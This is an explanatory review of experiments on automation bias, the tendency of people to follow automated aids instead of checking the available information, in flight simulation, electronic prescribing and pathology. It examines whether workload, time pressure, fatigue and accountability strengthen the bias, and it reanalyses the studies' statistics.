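# Automation bias under workload, time pressure, fatigue and accountability

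## Automation bias and the conditions said to change it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking the available information, which leads to errors. The aid can be a warning system in a cockpit, software that alerts a doctor to a dangerous prescription, or a program that proposes a reading of an X-ray. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied the tendency in the 1990s, when the aviation industry was automating flight systems to cut human error. They suspected that the new equipment would remove some errors and create others. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a policy study from a research centre at Georgetown University, raises a similar concern about artificial intelligence, that users lose the ability to meaningfully control a system.

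Many writers hold that some circumstances make automation bias worse. According to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (2023), for example, people grow more complacent about automation when they have too many tasks at once, face a complex situation or are tired. But busy and tired people make more mistakes even without an aid, so a count of their errors cannot by itself show that the aid misled them more. An experiment from the 1990s provides terms for this problem and the kind of comparison that solves it.

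### The flight simulation of Skitka, Mosier and Burdick

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors on a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments for them. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of such studies, describes the procedure and scores in more detail.

The 80 participants were undergraduates earning course credit, none of them recruited as pilots. Each worked alone at a colour monitor running W/PANES (Workload/PerformANcE Simulation), software that NASA Ames developed to imitate the monitoring and tracking work of flying a commercial aircraft. The screen had four quadrants. At the top right, a circular target drifted, and the student used a joystick to keep it lined up with a symbol for the aircraft. This task was continuous and took the most steady attention. At the bottom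 right, a pink square moved slowly across a map, and each time it reached a red or blue triangle the student had to press the button of that colour, to simulate radioing the aircraft's position to a tower. At the bottom left were four gauges. When one entered its red zone the student had to press that gauge's button, and when three did so together, a reset button. The student had ten seconds to respond before the gauge returned to normal.

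The top left quadrant displayed the Automated Monitoring Aid, which announced events as they happened and recommended what to do. Half the students had the aid, while the other half got no messages and were not told it existed.

After two five-minute practice runs, each student flew eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. The trials contained 100 events: 22 triangles on the map, 22 cases of three gauges going red together and 56 of a single gauge going red. The aid worked properly on 88 events, displayed nothing on six, and on the other six made a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka and her colleagues spread both kinds of failure evenly over the three types of event. They told the students with the aid that it could miss events and give faulty information, and that all the other instruments were always accurate, so the students were right to go by the instruments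 whenever the two conflicted.

The scoring of the six unannounced events was lenient. A student missed an event only by not responding at all, because even pressing the wrong button showed that the student had noticed something. On the six wrong recommendations, a student erred by following the aid.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
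| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or about 41%, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Skitka's NASA report also gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but a 41% miss rate means they caught 59%. The 65% is the share of wrong directives that students followed (3.92 of six) and was probably put in the wrong sentence. Aviation Today, a trade publication that covered the published article, reported the 41% and the 3%, which match the averages.

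Of the 39 students with usable scores, 38 followed at least one of the six wrong directives, nine followed five and nine followed all six. On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it caught 81% of events and gave the right directive 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. Students who guessed a higher rate of wrong directives tended to miss fewer events (a correlation of −0.35) and follow fewer wrong directives (−0.44), while those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors.

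Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid gave about five more correct responses than students without it. They gained about 11 on the 88 ordinary events and lost about six on the 12 where the aid failed. If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the gain would have disappeared once it failed on roughly one event in five, though they might have behaved differently if they had noticed that the aid was poor. Skitka and her colleagues write in their abstract that students without the aid did better on a monitoring task, which is true of the events on which the aid failed but not of the session as a whole.

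### Errors, checking and reliance

The two failures of the aid in W/PANES correspond to two kinds of error. An omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. For example, a gauge moves into the red, the top left quadrant stays blank, and the student does nothing for ten seconds. A commission error means following a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. For example, the aid reports that a gauge is in the red, and the student presses the button even though the gauge shows a normal reading.

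Checking the aid's output against independent information before acting on it, known as verification, would have prevented either error. In W/PANES this took a glance from one corner of the screen to another. A student who made a commission error may still have glanced, however. Skitka distinguished two explanations for such errors. People may fail to look for any further information, or they may notice the contradicting reading and give it less weight than the computer's message. Researchers cannot tell which happened from button presses. They need a record of where people looked or which screens they opened, or a task in which the contradicting information is impossible to overlook.

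Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. A student who never looks at the gauges is complacent even in a trial where the aid makes no mistakes. A student can also check as often as is reasonable and still miss an event that occurs between two looks. How much checking is warranted depends on how much time or effort a look takes, how often the aid fails and how much a failure matters. If a look takes a second and the aid gives a wrong directive six times in a hundred, not looking is hard to justify. Skitka uses the word more loosely, for a general slackness that people might show with or without a computer. The group without the aid had a 3% miss rate, which counts against that explanation.

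Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the aid, whether the aid is right or wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong. The students' 83 correct responses on the ordinary events partly reflect reliance, and their 3.92 commission errors are overreliance. Someone who ignored every message would make no errors on wrong directives but would lose the benefit of the right ones, so a low error count on wrong directives does not by itself show good use of an aid. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 experiment with an aid that recommended steering left or right, participants complied on 75.3% of trials when the recommendation was correct and on 56.6% when it was not. The difference of about 19 points shows that they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they still followed more than half of the wrong recommendations. In a simulated air traffic control task,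 Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found that people with the aid were more accurate than people working by hand when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

Alberdi (2009), writing about computer-aided decisions in health care, objected that the word "overreliance" reflects a misunderstanding of the causes and can lead to remedies, such as extra training, that do not address all of them. A person might follow a wrong prompt out of misplaced trust, but also because the prompt drew attention away from something else. Here the term describes only behaviour and does not imply that the person was lazy or credulous.

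### Workload, time pressure, fatigue and accountability

Skitka and her colleagues offered several explanations for the errors in their simulation, which Aviation Today summarised. One is that most people choose whatever takes the least mental effort, and a computer's message lets them skip scanning the instruments. Another is that people who share a task with a computer also hand over part of the responsibility for it. If the first is correct, anything that makes effort harder or leaves less of it available, such as other tasks, a deadline or poor sleep, should lead to less checking and more errors of both kinds. If the second is correct, making people answer for the result should give them back the responsibility and reduce the errors. To test either prediction, an experimenter must produce the condition and confirm that it took hold.

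Workload is the total demand that a person's current tasks place on attention and effort. Experimenters usually raise it by adding a task. In a later W/PANES study, Skitka gave some participants 75 two-digit multiplication problems to solve while they watched the screen. To check that the load rose, researchers ask for ratings, often on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire covering six aspects such as mental demand and frustration, or they see whether performance on another task suffers. The first W/PANES experiment included both kinds of measure. Students with and without the aid found the session equally difficult, reported equal effort and kept the joystick target equally well aligned, so these measures gave no sign that the aid lightened the work. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey made doing several tasks at once a condition for complacency.

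Time pressure means having less time for a decision than a careful person would take. Experimenters create it by imposing a limit, showing a countdown or shortening the interval between cases. A limit adds pressure only if it is shorter than the time people would otherwise take, so experimenters need to know that time, and they often ask participants how rushed they felt. W/PANES allowed ten seconds for each gauge event. Students without the aid caught 97% of the six critical events, so ten seconds was enough for participants who were watching the gauges.

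Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform caused by lack of sleep, the hour of the day or long spells of work. Researchers induce it by keeping people awake for a set number of hours, testing them at night or extending the session. They measure it with sleepiness ratings, sleep records and simple reaction-time tests, on which tired people respond late or not at all. Fatigue is hard to separate from automation because an aid can reduce it. According to *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, manual flying on long flights demanded continuous attention, which tired pilots enough to endanger safety, and the autopilot relieved that strain. The paper also cites evidence that automated systems make people cross-check information less often. An autopilot may therefore make a pilot both less tired and less watchful.

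Accountability means expecting to have to answer to someone else for one's decisions. In the laboratory, experimenters usually create it by telling participants before the task that they will be interviewed afterwards about what they did, while telling a comparison group that its responses are anonymous. The type of accountability depends on what the interview will cover. Participants under process accountability expect to be judged on how they reached a decision, for instance whether they looked at the gauge before pressing the button, while those under outcome accountability expect to be judged on whether the decision turned out right. Because the treatment is a belief, experimenters usually check it by asking participants at the end whether they expected to justify themselves.

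The four conditions overlap in practice. A second task raises workload and takes time from the first. A deadline makes the work feel more demanding, and a long shift adds fatigue to the workload and time pressure. An experimenter who adds arithmetic problems without allowing more time changes at least two conditions, and the shortage of time may affect the result more than the arithmetic does.

### Moderators and the comparison without the aid

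A moderator makes an effect stronger or weaker. Experience is a moderator that belongs to the person. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The loss was 60 points in the first group and 37 in the second, so experience weakened the effect without removing it. Workload, time pressure, fatigue and accountability are possible situational moderators, which are features of the circumstances rather than of the person or the aid.

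A situational moderator of automation bias, such as workload, has to change the effect of the aid, which is the difference between errors made with it and errors made without it. Suppose an aid fails to announce 100 events, and an experimenter counts how many of those events people miss under light and heavy workload. The figures below are invented, and each of the last three rows shows a different possible result under heavy workload.

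| | Missed without the aid | Missed with the aid | Extra misses with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light workload | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Heavy workload, harming everyone equally | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Heavy workload, strengthening automation bias | 5 | 35 | 30 |
| Heavy workload, weakening automation bias | 25 | 35 | 10 |

An experimenter who gave the aid to everybody would see misses rise from 25 to 35 in all three cases and would have no way to tell them apart. If heavy workload adds ten misses with the aid and ten without it, it makes people worse at the task and does nothing to automation bias. Only the group without the aid reveals this. (For an employer who has already installed the aid and will not remove it, the rise from 25 to 35 may be all that matters. It still would not show that the aid is to blame.)

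In the case where heavy workload adds the same number of misses with or without the aid, the aid multiplies misses by five under light workload but by only about 2.3 under heavy workload. A researcher who compared these ratios would conclude that workload weakens the bias. The analysis of variance, the usual test in these experiments, compares differences instead, and the difference is the same under both workloads.

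Commission errors are also hard to compare between groups, because people without the aid receive no directives to follow. Skitka therefore presented the 3.92 as a baseline description, with no comparison figure from the unaided group. Researchers can instead count how often people without the aid take the same wrong action unprompted, or compare the two groups' accuracy on the same cases.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a comparison of this kind. Participants prescribed medicines in a series of scenarios, some with incorrect advice from decision-support software and some, as controls, without the software. Some scenarios were interrupted, and some were more complex than others. Interruptions had no significant effect in any kind of scenario, though with incorrect advice, interrupted participants made 9.7% fewer commission errors (p = 0.08). Complexity raised commission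 errors by 9.2% in the control scenarios (p = 0.007). With incorrect advice, it lowered them by 5.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Complex cases were thus harder for people working without the software, but there is no sign that they made anyone more inclined to accept bad advice. If anything, the figures resemble the last row of the table, but the p-values apply to each kind of scenario separately and so don't test moderation, which is the difference between the two changes.

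Measuring that gap takes many participants. Suppose a researcher repeated the W/PANES experiment under light and heavy workload, with 40 students in each of the four groups and the same within-group variance as in Skitka's study (2.28). The standard error would be about 0.34 events for the number of extra misses caused by the aid at each workload, and about 0.48 for the change in that number between workloads. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 1.3 events, while the aid's whole effect on missed events in the original study was 2.26. If heavy workload made automation bias worse by a third, the experiment would fail to detect it more often than not, so a finding of "no significant effect" would not rule out a change of that size.

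## Monitoring an automated system while doing other tasks

Every student in Skitka's flight simulation had several jobs at once, with or without the aid, so her results cannot show how much the other jobs contributed to the errors. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had already tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, comparing people who supervised an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand with people who did nothing except supervise it. Only the people with other tasks became complacent. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the prevailing view in human factors research since then has been that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once.

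### Three flight tasks, one of them automated

The participants ran a flight simulation on an IBM PC, using a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, software that puts several cockpit tasks on one screen. They did two tasks by hand throughout, keeping a target aligned in two dimensions and managing the aircraft's fuel supply. The third task was to monitor the engine system. An automated routine detected malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed.

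*Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, a 2008 review by Singh, Singh and colleagues, describes the design more fully. Indramani Singh worked on both papers. The main experiment had 24 participants, none of them pilots. They flew four 30-minute sessions, each divided into three ten-minute blocks. The researchers varied the automation's reliability, meaning the share of engine malfunctions it detected. For one group, reliability stayed constant. The automation detected 14 of 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half of that group and nine of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

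If each block contained 16 malfunctions, the automation missed two per block at the high level and seven at the low level. Averaged over its two halves, the constant group therefore had 4.5 failures to catch per block, the same as the alternating group. The groups differed only in whether the failure rate changed as they worked.

After about 20 minutes with the automation, the constant group detected substantially fewer of its failures than the alternating group. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the gap to complacency and called their results the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. One plausible reason is that people keep checking automation that misses two malfunctions in one block and seven in the next, but get into the habit of relying on automation that performs steadily.

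In a second experiment, 16 people did only the engine task, with no tracking or fuel management. They detected the automation's failures very efficiently, and varying its reliability made no difference.

### What the two experiments can establish

The alternating group did the same three tasks as the constant group and had as many failures to find, yet it found more of them. This suggests that being busy does not fully explain why people with three tasks missed more engine malfunctions. Something about steady automation also made people worse at catching its failures, but only when they had other tasks.

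These results call for caution because the samples were small and the monitoring task may have been too easy. If the researchers divided the 24 participants evenly, each of the four reliability schedules had only six people. Participants who only watched the engine caught almost everything, and this ceiling effect could have hidden any harm from steady automation. A harder monitoring task might have produced a gap between the schedules even when participants had no other tasks.

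Parasuraman's experiments also cannot show whether multitasking changes the effect of automation, because everyone had the automation during the test sessions. Skitka's experiment had a group without the aid but no group with only one task. Together, the two studies cover most of the combinations of automation and number of tasks that such a test needs.

| | Monitoring plus other tasks | Monitoring only |
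|---|---|---|
| With automation | 41% of unannounced events missed (Skitka); poor detection when reliability was constant (Parasuraman) | Very efficient detection (Parasuraman) |
| Without automation | 3% of the same events missed (Skitka) | Not tested in either study |

If people who only monitor miss almost nothing with the automation, then it can be adding almost no misses, even though their miss rate without it is unknown. In Skitka's study, the automation added about 38 percentage points to the miss rate when people had other tasks to do. Together, the studies suggest that other tasks strengthen the effect of automation rather than only adding errors of their own. However, this comparison combines results from two simulators with different displays and kinds of aid. A single experiment that tested people with and without automation, both with and without other tasks, would be much better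 evidence.

Participants in the engine-only experiment detected nearly every failure, but the failures were frequent. Even the better automation missed a malfunction about every five minutes, far more often than a well-built aircraft system fails, so participants had regular reminders to keep looking. Psychologists have long known, as Singh and colleagues point out, that people are poor at watching for rare events even when they have nothing else to do. The experiment therefore shows that people can supervise an unreliable system well for half an hour at a time, but it is weak evidence about someone who waits months for one failure.

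### Follow-up studies with the same simulation

The same researchers then looked for ways to reduce the effect, and Singh and colleagues review the results. Experienced pilots missed failures much as the non-pilots had. A 1994 experiment found that moving the engine display from the edge of the screen, where people might not look, had no effect. The researchers concluded that the cause was a lapse of attention rather than a lack of eye movements towards the display.

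Longer training did not reduce complacency in one study, where participants did all three tasks by hand for either 30 or 60 minutes before the automation started. In a later set of three experiments, detection fell from block to block and from session to session, and neither longer training nor feedback on performance produced a significant improvement.

Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy found in 1993 that people detected more automation failures after they had temporarily taken the task back. The automation detected 87.5% of malfunctions throughout. In one group, every participant took over the engine task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, participants took it over only if they had detected fewer than 55% of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. A tone and a message warned them 30 seconds before the change. Detection had been similar in all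 groups before the manual period, and it improved in the blocks after the automation resumed.

### The attention account

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey give a general explanation of these findings in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. A person has limited attention to divide among tasks. The manual tasks need constant input, and the effects of neglecting them are visible immediately, because the target drifts or a fuel tank runs low. The automated task usually takes care of itself, and a person who ignores it for a minute normally sees no consequence, so attention moves to the manual tasks. On this account, complacency develops when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

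Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias depends on attentional processes similar to those behind complacency, and that the two are overlapping results of the same interplay between the person, the situation and the automation. Researchers had treated automation bias as an error of judgement, in which people use the computer's advice as a shortcut. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove complacency.

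The account fits the follow-up studies. If people miss failures because their attention is elsewhere, more skill at the engine task should not help much, but ten minutes of doing that task by hand should, because it forces them to attend to it again. The account also predicts that someone with a single task will not become complacent, and that adding a task alongside the automated one will reduce checking and increase missed failures. Making the work harder without drawing attention elsewhere should have much less effect.

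Braby, Harris and Muir (1993), cited by Singh and colleagues, reported that high workload could cause errors and system failures, while low workload could cause complacency. Parasuraman's group argued that complacency is different from the boredom of having little to do, and the engine-only experiment supports them, since the people with the least to do performed best. The two positions are hard to reconcile partly because automation lowers workload by design. A pilot with the autopilot on may have a light load overall and still have other things to attend to.

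To account for differences between people, Singh and his co-workers also developed the Complacency Potential Rating Scale in 1993, a 20-item questionnaire on attitudes to everyday automation such as cash machines and cruise control. They held that a trusting attitude leads to complacent behaviour only when combined with another factor, such as inexperience with the equipment, heavy workload, fatigue or poor communication among the crew. To test this interaction, a researcher has to measure the attitude and vary the situation in the same study.

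### Interruptions and longer lists in prescribing

David Lyell and his colleagues' prescribing experiment in Australia is a good test of the attention account because it varied load without adding a second task to do at the same time. The participants were 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each prescribed for nine fictional patients in a simulated electronic system. Each patient had a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The students had to prescribe all the medicines except that one. They could open a standard drug reference from the same screen, and the researchers told them to trust it over the software if the two disagreed.

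The software gave no alerts in three of the nine scenarios. In another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In the other three, it gave no alert about the dangerous medicine and a false one about a safe medicine. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, although half of the scenarios with alerts had a false one.

Each set of three scenarios contained one simple case, one complex case and one simple case with an interruption. A simple case had three medicines and three other facts, such as an allergy or a test result, while a complex case had eight medicines and nine other facts. The interruption came while the student was reading drug information. Before continuing, the student had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose.

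The table shows the percentage of students who made each error. An omission error here means prescribing the dangerous medicine, and a commission error means leaving out the safe medicine that the false alert concerned. (Without alerts, it means leaving out the equivalent medicine.)

| | No alerts | Wrong alerts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, simple | 45.8 | 79.2 | 33.3 |
| Omission, simple with interruption | 54.8 | 79.3 | 24.5 |
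| Omission, complex | 48.3 | 75.0 | 26.7 |
| Commission, simple | 3.3 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Commission, simple with interruption | 6.0 | 59.5 | 53.5 |
| Commission, complex | 12.5 | 64.2 | 51.7 |

Neither form of load made the wrong alerts more harmful. All four differences under load are smaller than the corresponding difference in the simple cases, but they should be larger if load strengthened automation bias. The largest narrowing is 14 points, for commission errors in complex cases. A rough calculation from the published p-values gives it a standard error of five or six points, so it may be more than chance. But most of it comes from the extra errors that students made in complex cases without alerts. A student who has eight medicines to enter instead of three is more likely to forget one, and the scoring would count that as a commission error. The narrowing therefore doesn't show that complexity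 protects people from bad advice.

These null results are only limited evidence against an effect of load in general. Lyell and his colleagues chose 120 participants to detect a difference of 25 points between wrong alerts and no alerts, and an effect of load could easily be smaller than that. They also doubted that the complex cases were complex enough, since students without alerts missed the dangerous medicine about as often in both kinds of case (45.8% and 48.3%). Interruptions may have had little effect because students had plenty of time afterwards and could see from their half-finished orders on screen where they had stopped. Only students who opened the drug information could be interrupted, and the researchers left out the scenarios in which that did not happen, including 36 of the 120 without alerts.

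*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment that left out the interrupted cases, provides better evidence that the complex cases were demanding. Students rated the complex cases as significantly more demanding than the simple ones and spent a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds on them, compared with 2 minutes 45 seconds on the simple ones.

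This analysis also used the system's logs of when students opened the drug reference. Among those who opened it, the share of time spent reading it fell from 33.6% in simple cases to 19.5% in complex ones. Combined with the median times, those shares give about 55 seconds of reading in a simple case and 63 in a complex one, which is about 18 seconds per medicine in the simple case and eight in the complex one. These figures are approximate because the times cover all scenarios, while the shares cover only those in which students used the reference. Students thus checked each medicine less thoroughly when the list was longer, but they opened the reference for the dangerous medicine about as often and made no more omission errors.

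The alerts reduced checking too. Students spent 34% of their time in the reference without alerts, 26.6% with wrong alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. Those who made errors had generally read less. With wrong alerts, students who made a commission error spent 23.6% of their time in the reference, compared with 29.7% for those who avoided errors. However, 45.9% of the students who opened the reference for the medicine behind a false alert still left that medicine out. Their problem was how they read or weighed the information, and an account based only on where attention goes would have to explain how someone can look at the answer and not use it.

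*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* summarises a separate analysis of the students' ratings of mental load. To the researchers' surprise, students who made omission errors reported lower load than students who did not. If high load caused the errors, they should have reported higher load. The most likely explanation is that checking is demanding, so students who checked carefully felt more load and made fewer mistakes. A correlation between load and errors can therefore mislead in either direction, and it is safer to rely on experiments in which the researcher sets the load.

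The simple cases are the strongest evidence against the view that automation bias requires competing tasks. The students had one task, three medicines to consider and no deadline, yet wrong alerts still raised omission errors by 33 points. This result would fit the view if reading the drug reference counted as a task that competes with finishing the list, but then almost any job would contain competing tasks, and no result could disprove the prediction that single tasks are safe.

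The effort needed to check the aid is a more useful explanation. In the engine task, participants could check with a glance at a gauge, but students checking a prescription had to open a reference page, read about the drug and compare it with the patient's history. Lyell and his colleagues suggest that automation bias may depend on how complicated it is to verify the aid, and that this difficulty adds up across tasks done at the same time. If so, people may skip a difficult check even when nothing competes for their attention, and may skip an easy one only when something does. The suggestion fits both experiments, but neither varied the effort of checking while holding everything else fixed.

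### Younger and older adults under heavy workload

McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011), in *Understanding the Effect of Workload on Automation Use*, varied the workload of younger and older adults who worked with an imperfect automated system. They distinguished compliance, which means acting when the system raises an alarm, from reliance, which they used in a narrower sense to mean doing nothing when it raises none. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

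Under high workload the younger adults complied more, even when complying harmed their performance. The older adults' compliance and reliance did not change with workload. The younger adults' result is the clearest evidence here that a heavier workload can lead people to follow wrong advice. Participants in the prescribing experiment were also young (24 on average), but they did not follow false alerts more often under high workload. As with Skitka's wrong directives, however, there is no matching figure for people without the aid, so the increased compliance of McBride's younger adults does not show that the aid did more harm overall.

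Older adults showed no change, perhaps because they already followed the system closely when the load was light, which would leave little room for an increase. Or they may have chosen a way of working at the start and kept to it, accepting worse results elsewhere. Either way, a finding about students in their twenties may not hold for a 55-year-old who supervises a control room.

### Competing tasks and harder tasks

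Researchers use the word "workload" both for doing another task at the same time and for doing a single difficult task, although the two affect checking differently. Both could produce the same score on the NASA Task Load Index, so a high score does not distinguish between them.

A competing task puts a price on every check. While a participant looks at the engine gauges, the tracking target drifts, and the longer the look, the worse the drift. A difficult task has no such effect by itself. A student with eight medicines to prescribe has more to do, but reading about one drug does not make the rest of the list go wrong. The student can take longer, and the students in Lyell's experiment did, spending about twice as long on the complex cases. (A deadline would change this, because time spent on one medicine would then be time taken from another.)

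The check itself can also be difficult. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), whose results Lyell and his colleagues contrast with their own, had people monitor a system with two kinds of display. The easier one had gauges with the danger zones marked, while the harder one showed only numbers, and participants had to remember the critical values for four types of reading. They performed worse with the numbers. This fits the idea that people miss more failures when checking is harder, but comparing numbers with remembered values is harder even without automation, so part of the decline probably had nothing to do with automation.

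A study of general practitioners by Goddard and colleagues separates these effects better. The doctors answered prescribing questions, first on their own and then with advice. Harder cases lowered their accuracy before they saw any advice but had no effect on commission errors. Lyell's experiment showed the same pattern.

The evidence for an effect of load is therefore stronger for competing tasks than for difficult ones, though the two were tested in different studies with different aids. Parasuraman's participants were like a doctor who prescribes while answering the telephone, and Lyell's were like a doctor with a complicated patient and half an hour without interruptions. A direct comparison would have to vary the difficulty of the case, whether there is a second task, and whether people have the aid. In a within-subject design like Lyell's, each participant could complete all eight conditions.

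## Pathologists estimating tumour cells against the clock

The medical students in Lyell's prescribing experiment had no deadline and could spend longer on a complicated patient. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 practising specialists who work with tissue samples to estimate the share of tumour cells in microscope images, with and without an AI system's estimate, and limited them to ten seconds per image for half of the images. They tested all four combinations of aid and time limit, so the study includes the unaided comparison that many studies of automation bias lack.

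The team published the work in parts. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) gave a first short account. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examined whether pathologists favour advice that agrees with them. The participants' ages and years of experience in that study exactly match those in the 2026 paper, so these papers almost certainly describe one experiment and do not independently confirm one another.

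### The share of tumour cells

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA for mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the percentage is too low, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, needs about 25% tumour cells. Overestimates are usually more dangerous than underestimates, because the laboratory may then test an unsuitable sample.

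The tumour cell percentage refers to the number of cells, not the area they cover. A few large tumour cells can fill more of an image than many small inflammatory cells, which makes the percentage easy to misjudge by eye. Counting every cell would be more accurate but takes too long for daily work, so pathologists normally estimate the percentage after a brief look. They often disagree. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two experienced pathologists estimated the percentage on 136 slides and differed by more than 20 percentage points on 51 of them. On one slide, one pathologist estimated 90% and the other 30%.

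This makes the AI's figure hard to verify. Participants in Skitka's flight simulation could check a gauge, but a pathologist who doubts an estimate of 40% can only make another estimate.

### The two rounds and the AI's errors

The participants were volunteers from a professional network: 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other pathology staff member. Fifteen had more than 15 years of experience. Each person first made estimates for 20 images without the AI, then did the same images with it at least two weeks later.

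In each round, participants assessed ten images with the time limit and ten without, in separate blocks. They were randomly assigned to one of four groups, which determined the set of images and the time condition they started with in both rounds. Each participant therefore saw each set of images under the same time condition in both rounds.

Rosbach and colleagues let a working AI system make its own mistakes, whereas Skitka chose in advance where her aid would fail. They trained the system on a collection of breast cancer images to detect cells, then ran it on a few images from that collection and on others from two different collections, one of which was of colorectal cancer. Its detections were highly accurate on about half of the study images and had substantial errors on the rest. The researchers controlled the errors only by balancing overestimates and underestimates between the two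 sets of images. The mistakes were therefore realistic, but they may have fallen on images that people also find difficult.

The program displayed its percentage along with one typical tumour cell and one typical healthy cell. Participants could also switch on coloured dots that marked every cell it had detected. The dots were the best available way to check the program's estimate, since they let a pathologist see which cells it had misclassified.

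### How far the estimates moved

To measure reliance, the researchers compared each person's aided estimate with the same person's unaided estimate and with the AI's figure:

reliance = |aided − unaided| ÷ (|aided − AI| + |aided − unaided|)

Suppose a pathologist estimates 30% alone, the AI says 50%, and the pathologist then estimates 40%. The aided estimate is 10 points from the unaided one and 10 points from the AI's, so reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. A pathologist who stayed at 30% would score 0, and one who adopted the AI's 50% would score 1.

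Mean reliance was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The published test result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.11 for the difference, so the effect could be negligible or nearly twice the observed difference. Rosbach and colleagues earlier reported means of 0.49 and 0.55, probably because they treated cases with three identical figures differently.

The time limit makes little difference to a single estimate. In one subset of the data, containing only inaccurate estimates, the median gap between the unaided estimate and the AI's was 15 points. With that gap, a reliance of 0.48 moves the estimate by 7.2 points and a reliance of 0.54 moves it by 8.1, so the time limit adds about one point. With a gap of 40 points, it adds only 2.4. Pathologists report tumour cells in coarser steps than this. In the Japanese hospitals of *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment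 in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, they used steps of five points below 50% and ten points above it. Mericoz, Kulac and Fırat (2026), in *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis*, had pathologists choose from bands such as 11–20% and 21–50%. An extra point would usually be lost in rounding unless the estimate was already close to a boundary.

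However, a small average change can come from large changes in a few cases. Reliance would also rise by 0.06 if pathologists under time pressure adopted the AI's figure outright in six cases out of a hundred where they would otherwise have ignored it. Those six changes would matter more than a one-point shift in all hundred cases.

### Following wrong advice

The researchers counted a case as harmful when a pathologist's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold, but the AI's figure and the aided estimate were both on the wrong side. Medical researchers call this a negative consultation. It happened in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. The time limit made no difference, with 19 cases among the 280 estimates made with the limit and 19 among the 280 made without it. In another 29 cases, a correct AI figure led a pathologist to abandon a wrong estimate.

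The equal counts are weak evidence that the time limit has no effect on how often people follow wrong advice. If the estimates were independent of each other, the uncertainty in the difference would be about four percentage points, so the limit could have raised the rate from 7% to about 11% or lowered it to about 3%. The 7% is also a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. A fairer rate would divide by only the cases where the pathologist's unaided estimate was right and the AI was wrong. There may have been fewer of these under the time limit, because unaided estimates were less accurate, and 19 cases would then be a higher rate.

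The number of negative consultations stayed the same under time pressure, but the aided estimates in them were off by 27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 without the time limit. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. However, each average comes from only 19 estimates, and the errors varied widely within both groups. The 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about six points, so chance could easily have produced it.

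Average accuracy over all the images gives a fuller picture. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true percentage, in points.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit | Added error under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 13.55 | 15.29 | 1.74 |
| With the AI | 11.74 | 12.23 | 0.49 |

The time limit reduced the pathologists' accuracy less when they had the AI, which lowered their average error by 1.8 points without the limit and by 3.1 points with it. The difference between those gains was far from significant (p = 0.46). The evidence that the limit harmed unaided estimates is also weak. The researchers report p = 0.045 from a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the expected direction, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Still, nothing in the averages suggests that the extra reliance made the pathologists less accurate.

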